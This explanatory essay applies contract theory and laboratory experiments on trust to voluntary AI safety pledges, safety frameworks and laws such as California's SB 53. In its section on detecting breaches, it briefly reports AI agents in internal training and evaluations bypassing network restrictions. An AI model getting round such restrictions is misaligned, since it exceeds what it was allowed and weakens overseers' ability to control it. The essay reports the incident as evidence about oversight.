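# Do formal clauses strengthen or crowd out informal trust in voluntary AI safety commitments?

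## What formal clauses and informal trust mean in AI safety pledges

Companies that build advanced AI systems promise to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to protect them from theft, to let outsiders inspect them, and in some cases to stop work if the risk grows too high. Most of these promises are voluntary, meaning no law required them. Some are a sentence or two of principle, while others run to many pages of thresholds and deadlines, and a few carry penalties. People disagree about whether the detail and the penalties make companies more careful, and research on contracts and trust outside AI gives reasons to expect either answer.

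One view is that written terms help. *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (Poppo and Zenger, 2002) argues from survey data that contracts make expectations and procedures explicit, while trust covers what the contract leaves out. *Trust and Governance* (Puranam and Vanneste) explains how this could work. Every clause has gaps, which a distrustful party will worry its partner might exploit, while a party that trusts its partner can use the same clause as a starting point when circumstances change. Detailed terms also help well-meaning parties avoid getting in each other's way. A written duty makes cheating easier to spot and punish, which should deter it.

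The opposing view is that written terms can damage trust. A partner who insists on an elaborate contract may reveal a lack of trust, and people who feel distrusted tend to trust less in return. Puranam and Vanneste add that a contract also stops trust from building over time, because good behaviour might be due to the contract rather than good character. A company under such terms may do only what the text requires. That would be a serious loss in AI safety, where nobody can list every danger in advance and much depends on what a company does beyond the text.

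### The terms, and a dispute over sick leave

*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) describes a dispute in the Boston Fire Department that illustrates most of the terms in this section. Until December 2001 the city's firefighters had unlimited paid sick days, and the department relied on them not to abuse the arrangement. That reliance is informal trust, the expectation that the other party will cooperate where no clause or penalty makes it do so. The department then set a limit of fifteen days and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. The limit is a formal clause, a written term that states a party's obligation precisely enough for an outsider to judge whether the party met it. Because the department could dock pay, the limit was also an enforceable clause, one whose breach a court, a regulator or the other party can penalise.

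After the fire commissioner limited firefighters to fifteen sick days, their sick calls on Christmas and New Year's Day rose tenfold over the previous year. The commissioner then cancelled their holiday bonuses, and the next year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. This looks like crowding out, which is a fall in voluntary cooperation caused by a new formal clause, penalty or control. It is only an anecdote, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes treat it as one. Anger over the bonuses may explain part of the later rise, and some firefighters may have read the fifteen-day limit as an allowance to use up.

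Clauses and trust are complements when more of either makes the other more useful. At a fire station, for example, they would be complements if a written rule on who covers an absent colleague's shift made it easier for willing firefighters to help each other.

A relational contract is an agreement that the parties keep because they value their future dealings, not because a court would enforce it. In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) point out that parties who know each other's business can base such an agreement on outcomes that only they observe, whereas a court-enforced contract needs terms that the court can check afterwards. Baker and colleagues note that the parties often have to understand the informal promise very clearly.

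Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, prefer to call this "assurance" rather than "trust", since each side keeps its word to avoid bad consequences. Puranam and Vanneste reserve "trust" for the expectation that a partner will not take advantage even when nobody could detect it. Informal trust in the broad sense covers both, but a new clause may not affect them equally. For example, it could reduce a partner's goodwill without changing its calculations about future business.

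### Precision and enforceability

How precise a promise is and who can enforce it are separate matters. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates three features of international agreements and argues that each can vary independently: obligation (whether a rule legally binds the parties), precision (whether it defines the required conduct unambiguously) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply it). For an AI pledge, enforceability is roughly obligation and delegation together. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security was moderately precise but explicitly not binding. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, is imprecise, but courts enforce it.

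At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish a safety framework, which is a company's policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anyone can check whether a company has published one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the twenty signatories that had not. Because the pledge was voluntary, it gave nobody the power to penalise them.

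California's law SB 53, by contrast, provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, partly because most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development. The scores measure documents, so a company may well do more than it wrote down. But a regulator who wanted to fine a company for failing to pause "as appropriate" would struggle to show a violation. Courts might make such wording more precise over time. Abbott and colleagues describe how European courts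 and officials turned loosely worded competition rules into a detailed body of law, and they regard vague rules with a strong interpreter as a common and effective response to uncertainty.

A pledge can also become more precise after it is signed. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Its four-point plan centres on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump called it morally binding, but *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) pointed out that the one-page text set no consequences for a company that ignored it. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to follow with control standards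 and board reviews in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Observers will be able to check on 1 January whether each company has an auditor, but the dates alone give nobody the power to penalise a company that is late.

The ten Dumfries House Principles, which several leading developers accepted in December 2026, are broader. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, they commit the signatories to "a human-centred approach" to AI. That phrase gives an outsider very little to test.

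Precision and penalties also solve different problems. Gibbons and Henderson distinguish a promise's clarity (whether others understand it) from its credibility (whether others believe it). Precision helps with clarity, and a penalty helps with credibility. If a promise is unclear, a partner who sees something unexpected cannot tell a misunderstanding from an attempt to game the deal. A penalty might therefore do more harm when attached to a vague pledge than to a clear one, because the company could be punished for a breach it did not know it was committing. A precise term with no penalty might help the parties coordinate without implying that either expects the other to cheat.

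### Who could notice a breach, and who could act

Pledges also differ in who receives them, which largely determines whether anyone would find out about a breach. In the table, "outside evaluator" means an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or investigates its conduct.

| Recipient | Typical pledge | Who could notice a breach | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | A published safety framework | Anyone, if a promised document is missing; mainly staff, if the breach is internal | Consumer-protection agencies, and state authorities where a statute covers the pledge |
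| A government | An accord on audits and controls | Officials and auditors, as far as the company lets them see | The government, by publicity or new rules, or by penalties if a law or contract provides them |
| An outside evaluator | Access to models, records and staff | The evaluator, if the company refuses access; less reliably, if it withholds information | The evaluator, by warning or publishing, or under its contract if it has one |
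| A rival company | A mutual promise to keep a safeguard or slow down | The rival, for public releases; hardly anyone outside, for training and internal use | The rival, by dropping its own restraint, or in court if there is a binding contract |

A breach is easiest to catch when a promised document is missing. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control. Failures inside a company are much harder to see, sometimes even for the company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions between May and July 2026. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic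 in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

A company can also avoid a breach by rewriting the pledge. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes AI developers revising their commitments unilaterally, with self-reporting as the only form of accountability. In July 2026, the Here & Now radio report *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* covered an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Some revisions are surely sensible, but Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

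Voluntary commitments may still be legally enforceable. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”*, a commentary from the law firm Kelley Drye, argued that the US Federal Trade Commission could enforce the 2023 White House commitments because it can pursue companies that break promises to consumers. US states have nearly identical powers. The commission considers the overall impression a statement makes on a reasonable consumer, so loose wording is not a complete defence. This is a lawyer's interpretation, not a ruling, and Kelley Drye concedes that most of the commission's privacy cases end in settlements, which gives courts few chances to test it.

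Wildeford notes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a safeguard that becomes common in the industry can also become a standard in negligence lawsuits, because courts judge reasonable care partly by what similar companies do. A cautious company lawyer might conclude from all this that promising less is safer.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment. But Rosenbacke and colleagues write that evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop". A contract could change that by giving an outsider the authority to halt a system.

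Rival companies have difficulty even checking whether the others are keeping their commitments. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that when an industry regulates itself, enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies, and that verification cannot work without a trusted third party. A company that suspects a rival of cheating can always respond by abandoning its own safeguard, but that defeats the purpose of the agreement.

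### Telling crowding out from ordinary non-compliance

A broken pledge is not in itself evidence of crowding out. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes give a stricter test, which compares two effects of an incentive such as a fine or a subsidy. The direct effect is what costs and benefits alone would predict. The total effect is what happens. Crowding out has occurred if the total effect is smaller than the direct one, and they call it "strong" if the total effect is negative, so that the incentive backfires. In their model the total effect per unit of incentive, starting from none, is

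Δθ/Δs = 1 + λ₀(λc/Δs + λm)

Here θ is the person's motive to contribute, s is the size of the incentive, and λ₀ is the strength of the person's values without an incentive. λc is the proportional change in those values from the mere presence of an incentive, and λm is the further change for each unit of incentive. The 1 is the direct effect.

An example with invented numbers shows why the test is easy to misapply. Suppose a company's voluntary motive to share incident reports has a strength of 10, and the existence of any fine cuts it by 30%, to 7 (λc = −0.3, with λm = 0). A fine worth 2 brings the total motive to 9, so the company shares less than before. A fine worth 5 brings it to 12, so the company shares more. A regulator who counted reports would see an improvement in the second case, but the total has risen by only 2 instead of 5 because the voluntary motive has fallen by 3, as it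 did in the first case. The model describes individuals, and a company has values only through the people who run it and work there, so the arithmetic is only a guide to what to look for.

To detect crowding out in AI pledges, researchers can look at conduct that no clause requires. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. If a later law specified exactly when developers must hold a model back, and companies then stopped pausing in any other circumstances, that would suggest crowding out. The evidence would be stronger if companies outside the law's reach went on pausing as before. It would be stronger still if the old restraint did not return after the law was repealed, because Bowles and Polanía-Reyes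 treat such persistence as a sign, though not proof, that the values themselves have changed.

Competition can break a pledge even when nobody has added a clause and nobody feels distrusted. In Gibbons and Henderson's account, a party keeps its promise while the long-term gain from cooperating outweighs the short-term temptation to defect, so cooperation can end if the temptation grows. Google's promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance seems to be an example. The company made the promise in 2018 after employee protests and withdrew it in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford mentions no new penalty or control before the withdrawal. He describes the wider problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies would gain from caution but each can gain more by cutting corners while the others are cautious.

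Competition and crowding out will often occur together, since legislators tend to act when an industry is moving fast. Looking at which promises companies stop keeping may help to separate the two. Competition should first weaken promises that are hard to keep, such as delaying a release. Crowding out should also weaken easy ones, such as answering an evaluator's informal question, because companies have become less willing to help.

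Comparing contracts across companies is not a reliable way to tell whether contracts crowd out trust. Puranam and Vanneste show that partners who trust each other may write shorter contracts simply because they need less protection. Longer contracts between more trusting partners are just as ambiguous. If managers add only enough detail to reach a fixed level of protection, this pattern can arise in their model only when contracts erode trust. If managers weigh all the benefits of a contract against its costs, the pattern can arise because contracts and trust reinforce each other.

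## How an enforceable clause changes the incentive to keep a promise

A new penalty can weaken a promise even when nobody resents it. Economists have shown this with models of relational contracts, which are based on what each party would lose if the relationship broke down rather than on psychology.

Take an AI company that promises a government to hold back each new model until outsiders have tested it. No court can enforce the promise. Whether the company keeps it depends on four quantities:

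- **The gain from breaking the promise (G)** is what the company gets, once, by cheating. It might be the extra revenue from releasing a model two months early.
- **The value of cooperation (C)** is what the company gets each period while the government trusts it, such as public contracts and lighter supervision.
- **The fallback (F)** is what the company gets each period after that trust has gone. It might be ordinary sales under whatever rules the law imposes.
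- **The weight on the next period (d)** is the value today of receiving 1 next period. It lies between 0 and 1.

The company keeps the promise if

G ≤ d/(1 − d) × (C − F)

If cooperation breaks down, the company loses C − F in every later period. Multiplying that loss by d/(1 − d), which is the sum of d + d² + d³ and so on, gives its total value today. As an invented example, if d is 0.8, the multiplier is 4. If cooperation is worth 10 a period (C) and the fallback is worth 5 (F), the company loses 5 a period, or 20 in today's terms, so a gain of 18 from breaking the promise is too small to tempt it.

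In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, Baker and colleagues use the same kind of condition but add together both parties' temptations to break their promises. In the example, the government might have promised to keep the company's test results secret and could be tempted to leak them. The joint gains from the relationship then have to outweigh the two temptations combined.

The weight d reflects the chance that the relationship will end as well as impatience. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) point out in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* that this chance has the same effect as a higher discount rate. By their formula, a perfectly patient company that saw a 20% chance of the relationship ending each period would also have a d of 0.8. An AI company whose managers expect one developer to pull permanently ahead within two years might have a much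 lower d.

### What a penalty does to the fallback

Suppose the government adds a clause that fines the company 3 for releasing a model early. The fine cuts the gain from breaking the promise from 18 to 15. But the clause stays in force after trust has gone, which can make losing trust less harmful to the company. Customers and officials who no longer believe the company can still count on the fine to keep it roughly in line, so they go on dealing with it. The net effect on the company's incentive to keep its promise depends on how much the clause raises its fallback, the payoff it gets once trust has gone.

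| Case | Fallback | Gain from breaking, after any fine | Cost of breakdown | Does the promise hold? | Largest gain, before any fine, that the promise can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 5 | 18 | 20 | Yes, by 2 | 20 |
| Fine of 3, fallback rises a lot | 7 | 15 | 12 | No, short by 3 | 15 |
| Fine of 3, fallback rises a little | 5.5 | 15 | 18 | Yes, by 3 | 21 |
| Fine of 3, fallback unchanged | 5 | 15 | 20 | Yes, by 5 | 23 |

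The general rule follows from comparing the two effects. A penalty P lowers the temptation by P. A rise in the fallback lowers the cost of breakdown by d/(1 − d) times that rise. The clause therefore makes the promise more secure only if

P > d/(1 − d) × (rise in the fallback)

With a multiplier of 4, a fine of 3 strengthens the incentive to keep the promise only if the fallback rises by less than 0.75. If the fallback rises by between 0.75 and 1.25, the promise still holds, but by a smaller margin than without the fine. If the fallback rises by more than 1.25, the promise fails.

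A larger fine can solve the problem. With the fallback at 7, a fine of 6 would be just enough to make the company keep its promise, and a fine above 8 would make the promise more secure than it was without a clause. A fine of 18 would remove the temptation to break it, so trust would no longer matter for that promise. The danger comes from moderate fines, which reassure outsiders but are too small to deter the company.

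California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million. At a multiplier of 4, a single fine of that size would do more harm than good if the law also made losing trust less damaging by more than $250,000 a period, a small sum for a leading AI developer. Nobody has measured whether the law has this effect, and it could have the opposite one, for example if a public finding of violation drove customers away. A clause that lowers the fallback, such as one barring a company from government work after a breach, always helps in this model.

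The rule is hardest to satisfy when d is high, but patient companies also have the most security to lose, so a clause that fails the rule may still leave their promises intact. At d = 0.9 the multiplier is 9, and even with the clause that lifts the fallback to 7, a company would lose 27 from a breakdown and gain only 15 by breaking its promise. At d = 0.5 the multiplier is 1. The same clause then makes the promise slightly more secure, but the company still breaks it because it would lose only 3 from a breakdown. If managers think the race will soon be over, a fine has to provide nearly all the incentive to keep the promise.

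### When a clause makes trust more valuable

The 1993 paper by Baker and colleagues reaches both results in a model of a firm and a worker. The firm promises a bonus for good work, which both sides can recognise but neither could prove in court. It can also sign a contract that pays a bonus based on a measurable but imperfect indicator, such as the quantity of output. If the firm breaks its promise, the worker never relies on such a promise again but will still accept a contract.

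If the measure is good enough, the firm can do well with the contract alone. It then has little to lose by breaking a promise to pay a discretionary bonus, so no such promise is believable. In one numerical example with a discount rate of 8%, this happens once the measure's distortion (a variance that is zero for a perfect measure) falls below about 0.92. The contract is still imperfect at that point, so the firm and worker may end up worse off than if they could rely on trust.

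The opposite happens when the measure is too crude for the contract to be profitable by itself. The firm would then shut down after a breakdown, so its fallback is zero with or without the contract. A better measure makes working together more valuable without changing the fallback, so the firm can credibly promise a larger discretionary bonus. At a discount rate of 9%, Baker and colleagues find that when distortion is between about 3.2 and 10.3, neither the contract nor the informal promise works alone, but the two work together.

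Baker and colleagues' main real-world example is Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment. Its workers earned about half their pay from piece rates and the rest from a year-end bonus based on supervisors' ratings. The bonuses came to roughly twice the company's after-tax net income, so management had a strong reason to keep the money. Baker and colleagues argue that the piece rates helped make the workforce so productive that cheating on the bonuses would have cost the company more than it saved. The case fits their model but does not test it, because they chose it as an illustration and a company as unusual as Lincoln may have kept its word for other reasons.

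If a clause also raises the value of cooperation, the simple rule becomes that the clause helps if P is greater than d/(1 − d) times (the rise in the fallback minus the rise in the value of cooperation). If the fine of 3 came with testing procedures that raised the value of cooperation from 10 to 12, the promise would hold even with a fallback of 7, because breaking it would bring a gain of 15 but a loss of 20 from the breakdown. An agreed format for incident reports might work this way for AI companies, because it makes voluntary sharing more useful but is worth little to a company that has stopped sharing.

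### What the simple version leaves out

The example assumes that one breach ends cooperation for good. In practice, both sides might gain by starting again, and a company that expects this has less to fear from a breach. A government that depends on two or three AI developers could find it especially hard to shun one of them forever. Baker and colleagues leave renegotiation after a breach out of their model. They also leave out punishments harsher than a return to dealing without trust, though they expect their main results would hold if these were added.

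The example also assumes that the government always notices a breach. If it notices only half of them, the expected loss from a breakdown falls from 20 to 10, and the company no longer has enough incentive to keep the original promise, even without a clause. The expected fine also halves, so the rule for whether a clause helps stays the same, but the clause's effect is half as large. For conduct inside an AI company, which outsiders rarely see, better detection could easily matter more than the size of the fine.

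Finally, the fine in the example punishes the broken promise itself. A court cannot do that in Baker and colleagues' model, because the informal promise concerns work that nobody can verify. The contract instead rewards a stand-in for good work, which creates a separate problem.

### Effort moves to what the clause measures

A clause can weaken safety even when nobody breaches it, by changing where people put their effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employee who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The burden on the employee depends on total effort, so rewarding one task draws attention away from the others. Their best-known example is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking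 and writing.

In this model, the harder it is to measure the neglected tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured task should be. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even when some tasks can be measured well. That conclusion assumes people will do a reasonable amount of work without an incentive, as teachers who care about their students presumably do.

Measured targets can also encourage cheating. Baker and colleagues describe how Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into unnecessary repairs, and Sears dropped the scheme in 1992, when California officials were preparing to close its repair shops in the state.

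For an AI company, the measured tasks might be running a listed set of tests and filing reports on time. The unmeasured ones would include looking for dangers that no test covers and taking an engineer's vague worry seriously. A regulator who fined companies for low scores on the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used could expect longer safety frameworks. The effect on model safety would depend partly on who wrote the extra pages. If the same few researchers had to write them and look for unknown dangers, the search would probably suffer.

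But the effect depends on the tasks competing for the same attention. A company could hire more people to handle the required reports, and some required tests may turn up problems nobody was looking for. As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI company could assign required testing to a team with firm targets and open-ended research to a team without targets.

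### Leaving terms vague on purpose

When some conduct can't be verified, the parties may do better by leaving open other terms they could easily have written down. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argue that such a contract is often the best one available, not a result of laziness or drafting costs. According to the economist Rasmusen, this is because a party that would otherwise be vulnerable to the other's opportunism can use the omitted term as a threat.

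When an outside evaluator tests an AI company's models, the company can be unhelpful in ways that nobody could prove, such as answering questions slowly or sending staff who know little. If a contract specifies exactly what the evaluator will publish and when, the evaluator has no way to respond to unhelpfulness, and the company loses nothing by it. In the earlier model's terms, the company's fallback is as good as cooperation. If the contract leaves the evaluator free to decide what to publish, the company has a reason to be helpful.

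This argument does not excuse the vagueness in many safety frameworks. *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (Sanga, 2017) summarises the theory that when part of one party's performance cannot be verified, the contract might give discretion to the *other* party. But a company that promises to pause development "as appropriate" keeps the discretion for itself.

Erkal, Wu and Roe (2014), in *Strategic Incomplete Contracts*, ran a laboratory market in which buyers offered contracts to sellers for goods of varying quality, and a computer enforced whatever terms it could verify. When it could verify quality perfectly, 81% of trades used complete contracts. When it could detect only coarse differences in quality, and each trading relationship had an 80% chance of continuing, about 65% of trades used contracts that left out even terms the computer could have enforced for free. With a 50%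 chance of continuing, most trades used complete contracts.

Vague terms therefore seem to help only when the parties expect to keep dealing with each other. In short relationships, Erkal and colleagues found that incomplete contracts did no better than complete ones and left traders less certain about what the other side would do. Sellers tended to reject bonus promises that looked too generous to be credible, and they were right on average, because buyers tended not to pay such bonuses in full. The subjects traded over small stakes in a laboratory, so the percentages will not carry over to AI companies. The dependence on future dealings is more likely to carry over, since the theory also predicts it.

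### Klein's case for formal terms

In *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, Klein (1996) takes a more favourable view of written terms. He argues that parties use courts and private pressure together to prevent hold-ups, in which one party exploits the other's dependence on the relationship. Each party has a limited amount of what he calls private enforcement capital, roughly what it would lose if the other side walked away. The prospect of this loss protects a promise only within a "self-enforcing range" of conditions. If market changes push the relationship outside that range, a party that had always kept its word may stop doing so.

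The last column of the table shows this range for the AI company. Suppose a rival releases a stronger model, and the gain from an early release jumps from 18 to 22. Without a clause, the company keeps its promise only if the gain is no more than 20, so it breaks the promise. With a fine of 3 and an unchanged fallback, that limit rises to 23, so the company keeps the promise. Terms can also move enforcement capital to whichever party is likely to need it. For example, if the company is likely to face more temptation later, the government could delay some of its payments to the company so that the company has more to lose.

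Klein's theory and that of Baker and colleagues are broadly compatible. Formal terms widen the range of conditions under which parties keep their promises if they restrain the parties without making a breakdown of trust easy to bear. They narrow that range if they leave the parties nearly as well off without trust as with it. The effect depends on the clause, so neither theory can settle the question for AI pledges in general.

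*Asset Specificity and Holdups* (Klein, 2009) gives an example of a clause that protected the more dependent party. General Motors agreed to buy all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years before Fisher built capacity specifically for General Motors. Once Fisher had spent the money, General Motors could not threaten to take its business elsewhere. An outside evaluator that builds tools for one AI company's systems is in a similar position to Fisher. A long-term access contract would stop the company from threatening to end access to get a softer report.

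But rigid terms also carry a risk. As Baker and colleagues summarise Klein's work, a shock can lead a firm to break an informal understanding by enforcing the letter of the contract. Suppose the evaluator's contract guaranteed access to every model the company released, at a time when the company released all its strongest models. If the company later kept its strongest models for internal use, it could refuse to let the evaluator test them and still comply with the contract.

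## Laboratory experiments on binding contracts and trust

In models of relational contracts, a clause changes what each side stands to gain or lose. But a clause could also change what the sides believe about each other. Researchers have looked for this effect by having people play simple games for money, with and without binding contracts, and their results seem to conflict.

### How a contract can hide trustworthiness

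In 2002, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan published an experiment that the Stanford Social Innovation Review later described. One player received $8 and could either keep it, leaving a partner with nothing, or give it to the partner, which tripled it to $24. The partner could then split the money equally or keep $20 and return $4. On average, giving the money away paid off only if the partner was more likely than not to split it equally.

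In a four-round game, all players who learned that their partner had chosen a binding contract handed over the money. After two rounds they learned that the partner had rejected the contract, and the share handing over the money fell to about 40%. Among players who never had a contract, about 86% handed it over at the start, and this share did not fall in the third round.

Malhotra and Murnighan argue that people credited their partner's good behaviour to the contract, so they learned little about the partner from two rounds of fair treatment. In *Normal Acts of Irrational Trust*, Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005) later linked this to the general psychological finding that people give less weight to one possible cause of an action when they can see another. They expect this discounting to be considerable when a contract, a social sanction or self-interest could explain a kind act. This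 is the mechanism behind Puranam and Vanneste's warning that contracts stop trust from building. For example, if a law requires an AI company to report every serious incident, officials learn little from a full set of reports about what the company would report without the law.

This mechanism does not fully explain the drop to 40%. If players had learned nothing about their partners during the contract rounds, they should have been about as trusting as strangers with no contract, 86% of whom handed over the money. Something else probably lowered trust further, most likely the partner's refusal to renew the contract, which looks like a plan to keep the $20. An AI company that withdrew from a binding agreement might lose trust in the same way, whereas people would learn nothing about the company's intentions from a law that expired on schedule.

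Malhotra and Murnighan recommend non-binding contracts, which tell both sides what to expect but still let each take credit for keeping its word. They also warn that reducing risk early in a relationship can make it harder to build the trust needed for larger risks later. Weber and colleagues describe an experiment that is consistent with this warning. Players chose how much money to send to a recipient, who could return some of it. On average, players who sent everything did best, followed by those who sent nothing. Those who sent a small or moderate amount did worst, because recipients saw it as a sign of distrust and returned proportionally less.

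Weber and colleagues also describe a bias in the opposite direction. People who depend heavily on a partner want to believe the partner is trustworthy, so they may search less for warning signs and excuse even flagrant breaches. This part of their work is theoretical rather than experimental. If it is right, a government that relies on two or three AI developers could give them too much credit for good behaviour, with or without a contract.

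### Penalties that reassure without deterring

*More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001) tested whether the strength of enforcement matters. In its game, a "client" decided whether to offer a contract to a "contractor" (the experiment itself used neutral labels). If the client declined, each got 50 cents. If the client offered the contract and the contractor kept it, each got $1.50. If the contractor broke it, a random draw, standing in for a court, determined whether the contract was enforced. If it was, the client still got $1.50 and the contractor got $1.20 after legal costs. If it was not, the client got 20 cents and the contractor got $2.50.

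In the experiment, 154 people at Berkeley and Harvard played nine rounds. For the first three rounds, the chance of enforcement was 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the session. In five of the six sessions, players changed partners every round. The table shows the average payoffs that the rules imply and what players in those five sessions did in the first three rounds.

| Chance of enforcement | Contractor's average payoff from cheating (keeping the contract pays $1.50) | Client's average payoff from hiring a cheat (declining pays $0.50) | Clients who offered a contract | Offered contracts that contractors kept |
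|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.37 | $0.33 | 51% | 51% |
| 50% | $1.85 | $0.85 | 93% | 32% |
| 90% | $1.33 | $1.37 | 100% | 86% |

When the chance of enforcement is 90%, cheating does not pay, so it hardly matters whether the contractor is honest. At 10%, a client loses money by hiring a cheat and has to choose carefully, which brings honest contractors more work. At 50%, clients do better by hiring a contractor who is sure to cheat than by hiring nobody, so they stop caring whom they hire, and cheats earn more than honest contractors. Bohnet and colleagues assume that people gradually adopt whichever attitude earns more, so in their model honesty spreads under weak enforcement and dies out under intermediate enforcement.

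They also work out where the harmful range lies. Count each side's gain from a kept contract as 1. Let a be the client's loss from an unpunished breach, b the contractor's extra gain from one, and c the legal costs of a contractor who loses in court. Enforcement crowds out honesty if its probability p satisfies

a/(1 + a) < p < b/(b + c)

In the experiment a and c were 0.3 and b was 1, so the harmful range ran from about 23% to 77%.

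Contractors were least reliable under intermediate enforcement, but overall cooperation was lowest under weak enforcement. Counting the clients who never offered a contract, 26% of possible contracts succeeded at 10% enforcement, 30% at 50%, and 86% at 90%. Weak enforcement made clients cautious, so they passed up many deals that might have gone well.

From the fourth round on, Bohnet and colleagues set the chance of enforcement at 10% for everyone. The share of offered contracts that contractors kept then rose from 41% to 77% by the final round, even though cheating paid better. Of the 69 contractors, 33 switched from cheating to keeping contracts, and none switched back. Contractors were most reliable in the last round, when there were no future offers to encourage. In earlier rounds, a selfish contractor might have kept contracts to encourage more offers, since everyone heard the group's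 results after each round.

In the session that began with 90% enforcement, contractors kept 12 of 14 contracts in the third round. They kept only 2 of 9 in the fourth, just after enforcement weakened, but 8 of 10 in the ninth. A collapse after enforcement ends may therefore be temporary if people go on dealing with each other. But this was the only session with strong enforcement, and groups varied a lot. Of the two groups that began at 50%, the one at Berkeley kept 32% of its contracts in the last six rounds and the one at Harvard kept 88%. Bohnet and colleagues found that a longer history of weak enforcement predicted more honest behaviour even after they controlled for differences between individuals, but with so few groups the result is only suggestive.

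The pairs stayed the same throughout the remaining session. All eight cooperated in round eight, but no client offered a contract in the final round, as relational contract theory predicts.

An AI law in the harmful range would have the same weakness as a moderate fine in the relational-contract model. Weakening the law further would not necessarily help, because honest contractors in the model gain from weak enforcement only if clients can recognise them. If clients' information is too poor, cheats win even under weak enforcement. The same could happen with AI companies if outsiders know too little about their internal conduct.

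### When trust makes enforcement more useful

*The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) varied trust and enforcement separately, which neither of the previous two experiments did, so it could show whether one makes the other more useful. The experiment, run at the University of Zurich, used markets of seven buyers and ten sellers, most of which ran for 15 periods. A buyer offered a price and requested a level of quality from 1 to 9. A seller who accepted could deliver any quality, regardless of the request. Each extra step of quality was worth 9 points to the buyer on average and cost the seller at most 3, so high quality could make both better off. Buyers saw only whether a purchase was worth 100 points or 10, which depended on both quality and luck.

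Under weak enforcement, buyers could pay less than they had promised, and everyone's ID number changed each period, so nobody could build a reputation. Medium enforcement made the promised price binding. Strong enforcement also gave everyone a permanent ID number, so buyers could return to sellers who had served them well and avoid those who had not.

Bartling and colleagues varied trust by showing buyers real results from an earlier experiment before trading began. Some buyers saw a market in which sellers had rewarded high prices with high quality, and others saw one in which sellers had delivered fairly low quality at any price. The examples changed buyers' expectations as intended. Sellers saw no example, and their expectations were close to those of the high-trust buyers. The low-trust buyers were therefore unusually pessimistic, and the experiment may be better evidence of the harm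 from distrust than of the benefit of exceptional trust.

The table shows the average quality that sellers delivered. The figures for strong enforcement are estimates from Bartling and colleagues' regression.

| Enforcement | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: no binding terms, no track records | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Medium: binding price | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Strong: binding price and track records | about 3.3 | about 5.5 |

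Trust made no difference when enforcement was weak. Buyers promised high prices but kept their word in only 11% to 13% of deals, and sellers soon stopped believing them. A binding price solved that problem. Some sellers delivered good quality in return for a generous price, and trusting buyers were willing to pay about twice as much as distrustful ones. But too many sellers delivered the minimum, so high prices lost buyers money on average. Trusting buyers gradually cut their prices, and much of the benefit of trust faded.

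Track records made the benefit last because trusting buyers could offer high prices, see which sellers responded, and keep paying only those sellers well. Distrustful buyers had the same opportunity but offered low prices from the start, so they never discovered which sellers would have repaid higher prices, and both groups' beliefs came true. Economists call this equilibrium selection, meaning that the same rules can support more than one stable pattern of behaviour and people's initial beliefs determine which one they reach. The pattern held until the last few periods, when quality fell in the high-trust markets.

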